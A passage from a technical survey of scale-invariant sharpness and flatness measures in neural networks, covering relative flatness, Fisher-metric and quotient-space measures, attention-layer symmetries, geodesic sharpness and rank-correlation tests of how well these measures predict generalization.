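The weight perturbation $WA$ is automatically proportional to the weights. Setting $A=rO$, where $O$ is a random rotation or reflection, and averaging the loss increase at a minimum gives about $\tfrac{r^2}{2m}\kappa$, with

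$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\operatorname{tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Here $w_s$ is row $s$ of $W$, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. The measure $\kappa$ is called relative flatness, although a larger value means a sharper minimum. For linear regression with squared error, $\kappa$ is a constant times $\|W\|^2$, the usual weight-decay penalty.

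Multiplying each row $s$ by $c_s$ multiplies the inner product by $c_sc_{s'}$ and divides the trace by the same factor. Relative flatness therefore stays the same when each unit in the layer is rescaled by its own factor, as batch normalization requires. It can still change if the incoming features are rescaled and the columns of $W$ are rescaled to compensate.

To correct for this, Petzka and colleagues first divide each feature by its spread over the training examples and multiply the matching column of $W$ by the same number. Their theorem uses the variance as the spread, but the correction works only with the standard deviation. Multiplying a feature by $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$, so dividing by the variance would leave a factor of $1/c$.

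According to the derivation, this measure should predict generalization when small changes to the features leave the correct label the same and the training examples represent the data well. *FAM* (2023) notes that relative flatness needs only one layer, so it takes much less computation than measures that use the whole Hessian. However, its value depends on which layer the researcher chooses.

### Minimizing sharpness over equivalent networks

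Another way to remove the dependence on scale is to take the lowest sharpness among all networks that compute the same function. Ibayashi and colleagues do this for rectifier networks without normalization. Multiplying layer $d$ by $\alpha_d$ changes that layer's Hessian trace from $t_d$ to $t_d/\alpha_d^2$. For a network with $D$ layers, minimum sharpness is therefore

$$\min_{\alpha_1\cdots\alpha_D=1}\ \sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{t_d}{\alpha_d^2} = D\,(t_1t_2\cdots t_D)^{1/D}.$$

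The equality follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. At the minimum, every layer contributes the same amount.

In the rectifier example with loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, the layer traces at a minimum are $\theta_2^2$ and $\theta_1^2$. Their sum is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,0.1)$, but minimum sharpness is 2 at both points.

Ibayashi and colleagues also show how to compute the traces exactly from first derivatives. For a classifier with $K$ categories, the method takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes over the data. On 1,000 examples, it took 0.021 seconds for a fully connected network and 0.334 seconds for a convolutional one, compared with 12.23 and 21.22 seconds for direct calculation. The advantage would shrink on a task with a thousand categories, because the number of passes grows with $K$.

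The approach fails for normalized layers because their scaling factors don't have to multiply to one. Enlarging a normalized layer's weights always lowers its trace, so the lowest possible value is zero for every function. Fixing the norm of each scale-invariant group at one would avoid this and give the block-scaled Hessian again.

*A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) gives a general method for building sharpness measures with a chosen invariance. One example uses the determinant of the Hessian to handle rescaling. The plain determinant can't distinguish between minima of a normalized network, because every scale-invariant group of weights has a direction of zero curvature, which makes the determinant zero at all of them.

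### Shifts of the output layer

Some changes to the weights preserve the function without rescaling anything. A classifier's output layer computes a score for each category, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix shifts all the scores for a given input by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, studied how this shift affects relative flatness.

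Let $h$ be the features entering the output layer, $W$ its weights and $p$ the predicted probabilities. For one example with cross-entropy loss, relative flatness and the upper bound that some researchers use in its place are

$$\kappa=\|h\|^2\operatorname{tr}\!\big(W^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W\big) \;\le\; \|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\big(1-\|p\|^2\big).$$

Exact relative flatness depends on how far apart the rows of $W$ are, so adding the same vector to every row does not change it. The upper bound contains $\|W\|^2$, which such a shift can make arbitrarily large. For example, if two categories have rows $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, then $\|W\|^2=2$. Adding $(10,0)$ to both rows raises $\|W\|^2$ to 202 without changing any predictions.

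Subtracting the mean row from every row solves the problem. Opazo proves that this gives the smallest value of the bound among all the shifted versions. Centering changes the bound little in trained networks. In five image classifiers, the uncentered bound was at first 10% to 12% higher than the centered one, and weight decay brought the two closer together. But another common convention, setting one category's row to zero, doubles the bound on average.

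Multiplying the bound by a correction factor is not enough if it serves as a training penalty. Write the bound as $s\|W\|^2$, where $s=\|h\|^2(1-\|p\|^2)$. Its gradient is

$$2sW+\|W\|^2\,\nabla s.$$

A shift that increases $\|W\|^2$ scales up the $\nabla s$ term but doesn't change how $2sW$ affects the predictions. The two terms usually move the predictions in different directions, so their combined effect changes in direction as well as size. Changing the penalty's strength can correct only the size. Opazo proves this for a single example with fixed features and at least three categories, for almost every set of predicted probabilities.

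One training step with the uncentered penalty made the predictions of equivalent networks differ in all 45 pairs tested, while the centered penalty kept them aligned. The test used deliberately extreme shifts, which raised the bound a hundredfold. The centered bound is still inaccurate. In ten small transformers trained on modular addition, it was more than 100 times the exact relative flatness.

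The same shift affects elementwise adaptive sharpness because it changes the sizes of the output weights, and therefore how far each can move, while leaving the Hessian unchanged. A large enough shift can make the measure arbitrarily large, even though it is invariant under every rescaling.

### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Two measures can both be invariant under rescaling and still give different values. For example, a normalized unit with loss $L=w_2^2/(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ has a minimum at $(c,0)$, where the only nonzero Hessian entry is $2/c^2$, for $w_2$. Elementwise scaling multiplies this entry by $w_2^2$, which is zero, so the scaled eigenvalue is 0. Scaling by the norm $c$ multiplies it by $c^2$, so the scaled eigenvalue is 2.

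Now describe the same inputs in axes rotated by 45 degrees, as if the unit received normalized sums and differences of the two original inputs. The weights at the minimum become $(c,c)/\sqrt2$, and the Hessian becomes

$$\frac{1}{c^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Elementwise scaling multiplies every entry by $c^2/2$, which gives a largest eigenvalue of 1. Scaling by the norm still gives 2. The unit computes the same function in both cases, and no value depends on $c$.

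| Measure | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise adaptive sharpness, as an eigenvalue | 0 | 1 |
| Scaling by the layer norm, as an eigenvalue | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness, without rescaling the features | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix-normalized sharpness | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Normalized sharpness, with row and column scales | 0 | 2.83 |

Elementwise scaling gives 0 in the original axes because a weight of zero can't move, however much the loss depends on it. Normalized sharpness has the same problem because the matrix has only one row, so the column scales act like separate scales for each weight. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also warns against scaling each perturbation by its own weight, and scales it by the norm of the layer or filter instead. But a single norm does not correct for rescaling individual weights or channels, so neither choice is best for every network.

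The scale can also determine which of two functions counts as flatter, as a model without normalization shows. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyze a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, so multiplying $u_i$ by a positive number and dividing $v_i$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The table compares two sets of coefficients under three measures, omitting a common factor. All three measures are invariant under this rescaling.

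| Measure | Formula | $\beta=(1,0,0,0)$ | $\beta=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, scales $\sqrt{\lvert u_i/v_i\rvert}$ for $u_i$ and $\sqrt{\lvert v_i/u_i\rvert}$ for $v_i$ | $\sum_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | 1 | 2 |
| Average case, elementwise scales | $\sum_i\beta_i^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case, elementwise scales | $\max_i\beta_i^2$ | 1 | 0.25 |

The model with a single nonzero coefficient is flatter by the top measure, equally flat by the middle one and sharper by the bottom one. (The original formula for the scales in the top row has the two ratios the wrong way round.) Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on the data. The sum of absolute values suits problems where only a few inputs matter, and the largest coefficient is more informative when many inputs matter about equally.

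### Logit normalization

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's output layer. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up this layer's weights widens the gaps between the class scores (logits), which eventually flattens the cross-entropy loss. Granziol's explanation of weight decay relies on the same effect.

In a two-category classifier with one weight $w$ and an input of one, suppose the correct category leads by a score of $w$. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct category, and elementwise scaling multiplies it by $w^2$. The scaled curvature is 0.42 at $w=2$, 0.17 at $w=5$ and 0.0045 at $w=10$, although all three classifiers make the same decision. Changing $w$ is not an exact symmetry of the function, because the probabilities differ. The variation in scaled curvature matters when researchers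 compare sharpness with classification error, which depends only on the decisions.

Tsuzuku and colleagues remove this effect by dividing the scores by their standard deviation across the $K$ categories before computing the loss. For scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ with mean $\bar f$, the normalized scores are

$$\tilde f_k=\frac{f_k}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K(f_j-\bar f)^2}}.$$

Logit normalization converts both $(2,0,-2)$ and $(20,0,-20)$ to about $(1.22,0,-1.22)$. It makes the whole output layer scale-invariant, because multiplying the output weights and biases by a positive number no longer changes the normalized scores. It does not correct for the softmax shift, which changes the sizes of the output weights without changing the spread of the scores.

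The normalized loss differs from the loss that training minimized. With ten categories, the normalized scores can't give the correct category a probability above about 0.76, so the loss can't fall below about 0.28 on any example. Weights at a minimum of the original loss may also have a nonzero gradient under the normalized one. Worst-case sharpness at a small radius would then measure slope instead of curvature. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe their choice of loss as heuristic, and other losses that ignore the scale of the scores could give different sharpness values.

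## Measures defined by a metric on parameter space

Adaptive sharpness changes how far each weight may move, which amounts to measuring the length of a weight change differently. A metric is a rule for measuring that length. It assigns each point $w$ in weight space a symmetric matrix $G(w)$ with only positive eigenvalues, and the squared length of a small change $\delta$ is $\delta^\top G(w)\,\delta$. If $G$ is the identity matrix $I$, the squared length is the ordinary sum of squares, and the metric is called Euclidean.

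Hessian eigenvalues depend on such a rule because they measure curvature per unit of squared length. The raw sharpness is the largest value of $\delta^\top H\delta/\delta^\top\delta$, whose denominator is the Euclidean squared length. With another metric it becomes

$$\max_\delta \frac{\delta^\top H\delta}{\delta^\top G\,\delta} = \lambda_{\max}(G^{-1}H).$$

It is easy to overlook the Euclidean metric, since multiplying by $I$ changes nothing.

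Adaptive sharpness fits this scheme because its perturbations, $T_wz$ with $z$ no longer than $\rho$, are exactly those of length at most $\rho$ under the metric $G=(T_wT_w^\top)^{-1}$. The block-scaled Hessian $DHD$ also fits, because it has the same eigenvalues as $D^2H$, which is $G^{-1}H$ for $G=D^{-2}$.

### New coordinates and rescaled weights

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show what happens to these eigenvalues when one describes the same weights in new coordinates $\psi=\varphi(w)$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial\psi_i/\partial w_j$. At a minimum, the Hessian and the metric change in the same way:

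$$\hat H = J^{-\top}HJ^{-1}, \qquad \hat G = J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat G^{-1}\hat H = J\,(G^{-1}H)\,J^{-1}.$$

The last expression has the same eigenvalues as $G^{-1}H$, and so the same trace, determinant and eigenvalue ratios. Away from a minimum, the Hessian needs a correction term that depends on the gradient and on how the metric varies from point to point. The gradient covariance $K$ follows the same rule as $\hat H$ at every point, so the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}K$ do not depend on the coordinates either.

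Invariance under a change of coordinates does not remove the dependence on weight scale. A change of coordinates relabels the same weights, whereas rescaling changes the weights themselves but leaves the network's function unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues draw this distinction and leave symmetries to future work.

In polar coordinates, with length $r$ and angle $\phi$, the normalized unit's loss $w_2^2/(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ becomes $\sin^2\phi$. The largest eigenvalue of its plain Hessian is then 2 at every minimum, regardless of $r$, but this calculation implicitly replaces the Euclidean metric with a different one. The Euclidean metric in polar coordinates is $\operatorname{diag}(1,r^2)$, because turning by a given angle moves a long weight vector farther than a short one. Including that metric gives $2/r^2$, the raw sharpness in the original coordinates.

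Eigenvalue ratios behave the same way. At norms $(1,10)$, the two-layer example has nonzero eigenvalues 10 and 0.02, a ratio of 500. Measuring the second layer's weights in units ten times as large changes the smaller eigenvalue to 2 and the ratio to 5. Converting the metric to the new units as well keeps the ratio at 500, but an equivalent network at norms $(1,1)$ still has a ratio of 5.

To give equivalent networks the same eigenvalues, the metric itself has to vary with the weights. If $L(Aw)=L(w)$ for an invertible matrix $A$, it must satisfy

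$$G(Aw)=A^{-\top}G(w)A^{-1}.$$

For scale-invariant weights this means $G(cw)=G(w)/c^2$. The Euclidean metric fails the test, and $I/\|w\|^2$ passes it.

### A metric built from the network's outputs

The Fisher information matrix passes this test for every symmetry of the network, including any that nobody has identified. It measures a weight change by its effect on the predictions. For a classifier with predicted probabilities $p_i$ on example $i$, let $J_i$ now contain the derivatives of the category scores with respect to the weights. Then

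$$F=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M J_i^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big)J_i.$$

For a small parameter change $\delta$, the quantity $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $Aw$ and $w$ give the same function, the derivatives at $Aw$ are $J_iA^{-1}$, so $F$ changes exactly as the condition requires.

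In *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022) illustrate why the Euclidean metric can mislead. They trained a network with 5,393 parameters to separate three groups of points in the plane. Only a few eigenvalues of $F$ were well above zero. Moving the weights along their eigenvectors shifted the boundaries between the groups, while a step of the same Euclidean length along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue barely moved them.

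The eigenvalues of $F^{-1}H$ carry little information. For squared error at a perfect fit, the Hessian is a constant times the Fisher matrix, so every nonzero eigenvalue equals that constant for any network. With cross-entropy this relation is not exact, but Jang and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian under mild conditions, which would put the eigenvalues near one.

Jang and colleagues instead measure the gradients $g_i$ of the individual training examples:

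$$\text{IGS}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M g_i^\top F^{\dagger}g_i.$$

The pseudo-inverse $F^\dagger$ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of $F$ and leaves the others at zero. At a critical point, this information geometric sharpness (IGS) equals the trace of $F^\dagger K$. Replacing $F$ with the Hessian gives a quantity similar to Takeuchi's information criterion, a classical estimate of the generalization gap for models fitted by maximum likelihood.

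IGS stays the same under a change of coordinates, even a nonlinear one. Jang and colleagues criticize the Hessian trace, relative flatness and other measures for lacking this property. But if Kristiadi and colleagues are right, the criticism applies only when one recomputes a measure in the new coordinates without transforming its metric.

A more serious problem arises when a network has many more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. Suppose the score derivatives of all the training examples are linearly independent. The same derivatives then appear in the gradients and in $F$, and they cancel:

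$$\text{IGS}=\sum_{i=1}^M\frac{1-p_i^*}{p_i^*},$$

where $p_i^*$ is the predicted probability of the correct category. A network that gives the correct category a probability of 0.99 on each of 1,000 examples has an IGS of 10.1, however its loss surface curves. The sum of its training losses is 10.05, almost the same number. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, networks with this many parameters do in practice have independent derivatives. In that regime the exact measure says little about why two networks with the same training loss generalize differently. Jang and colleagues report that penalizing IGS during training significantly improved performance, but a useful penalty need not be a good way to compare trained networks.

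### Directions of zero length

Normalization makes the Fisher matrix singular, meaning that it has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. If $w$ is scale-invariant, the scores at $cw$ do not depend on $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $J_iw=0$ for every example, and therefore

$$w^\top F\,w=0.$$

Each scale-invariant group adds a direction, lengthening that group's weights, in which $F$ gives every change zero length. Strictly speaking, $F$ is then not a metric, because a metric gives every nonzero change a positive length. Jang and colleagues call it a pseudo metric.

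Using the pseudo-inverse in this measure discards no part of the gradients, because they have no component in directions of zero Fisher length. To first order, a weight change in one of these directions leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, so it can't change the loss on any training example.

People often use damping instead, which adds a small constant to the diagonal and replaces $F$ by $F+\mu I$. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a damped Fisher matrix no longer measures distances between predictions but is still an admissible metric, since any matrix with only positive eigenvalues is admissible. That is true for changes of coordinates, but $\mu I$ fails the condition for rescaled weights.

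For the same normalized unit, with output $w_2/\|w\|$ and squared error, the Fisher matrix at the minimum $(c,0)$ is $\operatorname{diag}(0,1/c^2)$ and the Hessian is $\operatorname{diag}(0,2/c^2)$. The relative curvature is therefore 2 without damping and $2/(1+\mu c^2)$ with damping $\mu$.

| Weight norm $c$ | Pseudo-inverse | Damping with $\mu=0.01$ | Damping with $\mu/\lVert w\rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
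| 0.1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

With a fixed constant, the largest weights appear a hundred times flatter than the smallest. Dividing the constant by the squared norm of each scale-invariant group avoids this.

In practice, computing the pseudo-inverse requires a cutoff below which eigenvalues are treated as zero, as computing a condition number does. At $c=100$, a cutoff of 0.001 would discard the Fisher eigenvalue of 0.0001 and change the result from 2 to 0.

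*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the symmetry part of the problem by removing the symmetry directions before defining a metric. It then measures the remaining directions by how much they change the network's function. This works only at regular points, where the symmetry directions are well behaved. The study covers shallow networks.

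A metric computed only from the training examples may not be invertible even after symmetries are removed. With ten categories and 50,000 training images, the Fisher matrix has rank at most 450,000, because each image contributes at most nine independent directions. A network with a million weights would then have at least 550,000 independent directions of zero length, and filter scales would typically account for only a few thousand of them.

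*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* resolves the degeneracy along symmetry directions by using the ordinary Euclidean metric to choose one weight change to represent each change of function. Unlike damping, this does not alter Fisher lengths, because adding a symmetry direction to a weight change does not change its effect on the outputs.

### The Fisher-Rao norm

Liang and colleagues proposed the Fisher-Rao norm as a measure of a network's capacity. Jang and colleagues give its formula as $w^\top F w$, where $w$ is the vector of all the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. This is the squared length of $w$ under the Fisher metric.

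If every weight is scale-invariant, the norm is zero for every function the network can compute, like the single-unit version of relative flatness. (With stored batch statistics, neither need be zero.)

Most real networks have an ordinary output layer. Suppose it has no bias and is the only layer that is not scale-invariant. The derivative of the scores along the whole weight vector then comes from the output layer alone and equals the scores $f_i$ themselves. The Fisher-Rao norm becomes

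$$w^\top Fw=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M f_i^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big)f_i,$$

the variance of the scores under the predicted probabilities, averaged over the examples. With two categories, this is the same scaled curvature that fell from 0.42 to 0.0045 in the logit example as the correct category's lead grew from 2 to 10. The norm thus measures mostly how confident the classifier is, and nothing about the normalized layers enters except through the scores.

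The norm also can't be used to compare networks with and without normalization. In a rectifier network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^L$, which adds a factor of $L^2$ to the formula. A ten-layer network of this kind would have a norm 100 times that of a normalized network with the same scores.

### Equivalent weights as a single point

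Another approach is to treat all weight settings related by a symmetry as one point, which gives a quotient space. For the unit with two normalized weights, each ray from the origin becomes a point, so the quotient space is the circle of possible directions.

Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima*, built such a space for rectifier networks, in which layers can be multiplied by positive factors whose product is one. To measure lengths they divide each layer's squared change by the layer's squared norm:

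$$\|\delta\|_G^2=\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|\delta_l\|^2}{\|W_l\|^2}.$$

A change in the weights has a vertical part, which only moves between equivalent settings, and a horizontal part, which is perpendicular to the vertical part under the metric. Only the horizontal part moves to a different point of the quotient space. The sharpness measure is the largest curvature of the loss per unit of squared length in this space.

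At a minimum, without biases, this is the largest eigenvalue of $DHD$, where $D$ contains the norm of each layer. The vertical directions have no curvature, so leaving them out does not change the maximum. In the example with loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, the scaled Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

at every minimum, and the measure is 2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$.

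Rangamani and colleagues checked the invariance numerically. They multiplied the layers of a three-layer network by 100, 30 and 1/3000, and the measured sharpness changed by less than one part in a million. For a five-layer convolutional network, the largest change was about five parts in a million.

The same metric suits any network in which each layer has a single free scale, because it does not require the layers' scaling factors to multiply to one. The paper describes batch normalization as compatible with this construction, although the metric would then need one norm per filter. The experiments did not include batch normalization. For rescaling individual units, the paper suggests dividing each weight's squared change by the square of that weight, which gives the metric behind elementwise adaptive sharpness.

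They then compared small-batch and large-batch training on handwritten digits (the top two rows of the table) and on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.096 | 73,805 | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| LeNet | 0.00006 | 4.03 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| AlexNet type | 1,790 | 28,533 | 73.2% | 71.5% |
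| VGG-16 type | 69 | 25,395 | 75.9% | 68.6% |

The large-batch network is sharper in every row, so layer rescaling can't explain the pattern that Keskar and colleagues found. The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Sharpness rises by a factor of about 67,000 for LeNet, which loses 0.6 points of accuracy, but only about 370 for the VGG network, which loses 7.3 points. The large-batch runs also used ten times the learning rate. All the networks reached a cross-entropy loss of around 0.0001, where small differences in confidence can change the curvature a lot. Scaling by layer norms does not correct for confidence.

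*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) extends quotient flatness to other smooth symmetries. It proves that if a linearized version of stochastic gradient descent on the quotient space is stable at a solution that fits the training data, the curvature there is bounded. Low curvature limits how fast the output changes with the input, which gives a generalization bound. However, the quotient space of a normalized network contains no weight norm, and in ordinary training the norm sets the effective learning rate. Stability on the quotient space therefore does not determine whether ordinary training is stable at the same solution.

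### The matrix symmetry of attention

Attention layers have a larger symmetry than rescaling. The attention one token pays to another depends on the query matrix $W_q$ and the key matrix $W_k$ only through the product $W_qW_k^\top$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(W_qA^{-1})(W_kA^\top)^\top = W_qA^{-1}A\,W_k^\top = W_qW_k^\top.$$

One can therefore stretch, rotate or mix the internal coordinates of an attention head without changing the function it computes. The value and output matrices have the same symmetry. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) suspect that these symmetries are why existing measures correlate poorly with generalization in transformers.

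They calculate that the symmetry makes half the parameters of a single-head attention layer redundant. With several heads the share is smaller, because $A$ can mix coordinates only within a head. In the usual design, where the heads divide the layer's width, the share is about 4% with 12 heads. Normalizing the queries and keys removes most of the query-key symmetry, because a general $A$ changes the relative lengths of the queries. The value-output symmetry remains.

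The earlier corrections fail, for example, when the loss is $\tfrac12\|UV^\top-I\|^2$ and $U$ and $V$ are 2-by-2 matrices. The table gives the largest scaled Hessian eigenvalue at three equivalent minima.

| Weights | Elementwise scaling | One norm per matrix | Metrics of da Silva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U=V=I$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both rotated by 45° | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| $U=\operatorname{diag}(0.1,10)$, $V=\operatorname{diag}(10,0.1)$ | 2 | 20,002 | 2 |

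Elementwise scaling handles stretching along the coordinate axes but not rotation, and one norm per matrix does the opposite.

Da Silva and colleagues use two metrics that handle both. For changes $\delta_U$ and $\delta_V$, the squared lengths are

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big((U^\top U)^{-1}\delta_U^\top\delta_U+(V^\top V)^{-1}\delta_V^\top\delta_V\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta_UV^\top\|^2+\|U\delta_V^\top\|^2.$$

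The invariant metric (left) measures each matrix's change relative to the matrix itself. The mixed metric (right) measures how much each change alters the product $UV^\top$.

The mixed metric is invariant to the symmetry inside attention, but not to the scale symmetry that normalization gives a transformer's residual stream. This scale symmetry multiplies each attention output matrix by $c$, with no compensating change in the value matrix. Under the invariant metric, equivalent weight changes have the same length before and after this rescaling, but under the mixed metric they become $c$ times as long. For $c=10$, the curvature measured with the mixed metric in these attention weights is therefore 100 times smaller after the rescaling.

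### Perturbations along shortest paths

Geodesic sharpness also changes the path that the perturbation follows. A geodesic is a curve that gives the shortest route between nearby points under the metric, as a straight line does in Euclidean space. da Silva and colleagues start at the trained weights with a horizontal velocity $\xi$ of length at most $\rho$ and follow the geodesic $\gamma_\xi$ for one unit of time. Geodesic sharpness is the largest loss increase among the endpoints, averaged over batches of data:

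$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\rho} L(\gamma_\xi(1))-L(\gamma_\xi(0)).$$

With two positive weights and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, a horizontal velocity changes both weights by the same fraction $B$ per unit of time. At a minimum of the loss, the horizontal velocity with $B=0.1$ has the same length under both metrics.

| Path | Weights after one unit of time | New product for $B=0.1$ | Loss |
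|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | each multiplied by $1+B$ | 1.210 | 0.0221 |
| Geodesic, invariant metric | each multiplied by $e^B$ | 1.221 | 0.0245 |
| Geodesic, mixed metric | each multiplied by $\sqrt{1+2B}$ | 1.200 | 0.0200 |

Each of the three results is the same at $(1,1)$ as at $(10,0.1)$. This holds for the straight line as well as the geodesics, so the invariance comes from the metric, not the shape of the path. At a minimum of the loss, the results for the three paths differ only in terms of order $B^3$ and above, so the choice of path matters mainly for larger perturbations. With $B=-1$, for example, the straight line sets both weights to zero, which the geodesic of the invariant metric cannot do.

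Da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics of attention layers, so they use the approximation

$$\gamma_\xi(1)\approx w+\xi-\tfrac12\,\Gamma(\xi,\xi),$$

where $\Gamma$ depends on how the metric changes from place to place. For a single weight under the invariant metric, this gives $\theta_1(1+B+\tfrac12B^2)$, the start of the series for $\theta_1e^B$. Dropping the correction leaves a straight line. If the metric also divides each weight's change by that weight, the result is elementwise adaptive sharpness. For attention weights, going from adaptive to geodesic sharpness therefore changes both the metric and the path.

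They search for the worst velocity with Auto-PGD, the method that Andriushchenko and colleagues used for adaptive sharpness. The invariant metric requires solving a matrix equation to keep the velocity horizontal, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the head size. The head size was only 64 in their transformer experiments, and they expect the passes through the network to take most of the time.

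Two practical choices make the invariance less complete than the theory suggests. First, the construction needs $U$ and $V$ to have full column rank, which trained weights don't guarantee, so the implementation adds a small multiple of the identity to $U^\top U$. Like damping, this can bring back some dependence on the choice of equivalent weights when a matrix is nearly singular, but a small enough constant did not affect the results in the reported experiments. Second, the implementation keeps elementwise scaling for everything outside attention, including the fully connected and normalization layers. Geodesic sharpness for a whole transformer therefore still depends on shifts of the output layer that leave the predictions unchanged, and a zero weight outside attention still can't be perturbed.

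### Many metrics respect the same symmetry

Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry does not determine the metric, and they compare choosing one to choosing a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the steps of gradient descent. They argue that requiring the metric to be compatible with the symmetry greatly restricts the choice. This requirement restricts how a metric varies among equivalent weights, but it places no comparable limit on how the metric varies between different functions, and comparisons between functions depend on that variation.

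The loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-\beta)^2$ is minimized when the network multiplies its input by $\beta$. The largest eigenvalue of $G^{-1}H$ at a minimum depends on the metric $G$ as follows.

| Metric | Formula | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | $2\beta^2$ | 2 | 18 |
| Mixed | $2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Invariant, multiplied by $(\theta_1\theta_2)^4$ | $2/\beta^2$ | 2 | 0.22 |

All three metrics respect the symmetry, yet the function with $\beta=3$ is sharper under one, equally sharp under another and flatter under the last. For any network, multiplying a suitable metric by a positive number that depends only on the network's function gives another suitable metric and divides the sharpness by that number. The choice of these numbers can therefore put any set of different functions with nonzero sharpness in any order.

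The last metric in the table is artificial, but the other two also measure different things in the linear model with coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. Da Silva and colleagues solve this model by hand for inputs scaled so that the coefficients do not interact. Close to a minimum, the invariant metric gives a sharpness proportional to the largest $\beta_i^2$, the same quantity as elementwise adaptive sharpness. Away from the minimum, and for a small radius, the mixed metric gives a sharpness proportional to the distance between the learned coefficients and the least-squares solution. In this model the squared distance equals the training loss minus its minimum, so the mixed metric's sharpness reflects how well the model fits the training data.

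Choosing between such metrics requires a reason beyond symmetry. For the stability of plain gradient descent, the Euclidean metric is justified because the algorithm's steps use it. For generalization, a bound can justify the choice, as in the work of Tsuzuku and colleagues, but their result still depends on the distribution chosen before training and the number of separate noise levels allowed.

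## How well scale-invariant measures predict generalization

Many measures assign the same sharpness to equivalent networks, so researchers have tried to choose between them by experiment. They train a collection of networks, compute a measure for each and check whether the sharper networks generalize worse. Early tests on small image datasets looked promising. Later tests on transformers mostly found weak correlations, or strong ones in which the sharper networks generalized better.

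### Kendall's rank correlation

Most of these studies use Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which depends only on the order of the networks. Two networks form an agreeing pair if the sharper one also has the larger generalization gap, and a disagreeing pair if it has the smaller one. For $M$ networks,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{M(M-1)/2}.$$

Take four networks:

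| Network | Sharpness | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 points |
| B | 2 | 6 points |
| C | 3 | 2 points |
| D | 4 | 3 points |

The pairs (A, B) and (C, D) agree and the other four disagree, so $\tau=(2-4)/6=-0.33$. Without ties, the share of agreeing pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, which here is one third.

Suppose that A and B trained on the original images, while C and D also trained on randomly altered copies (data augmentation). Then $\tau$ is 1 within each group but negative across all four networks. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it occurs repeatedly in the experiments.

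Chance also affects $\tau$. If two rankings were unrelated, $\tau$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 for 35 networks and about 0.08 for 72.

### Early results on small image datasets

Kwon and colleagues found that sharpness predicts generalization much better when corrected for weight scale. They trained a WideResNet-28-2, a batch-normalized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 625 combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, using five values of each. They kept the networks with more than 99% training accuracy and compared worst-case sharpness in an ordinary ball with elementwise adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. The lower rows of the table average $\tau$ over groups of networks that differ in only one setting.

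| Networks compared | Uncorrected sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Differing in batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Differing in learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Differing in weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Differing in dropout | 0.102 | −0.092 |

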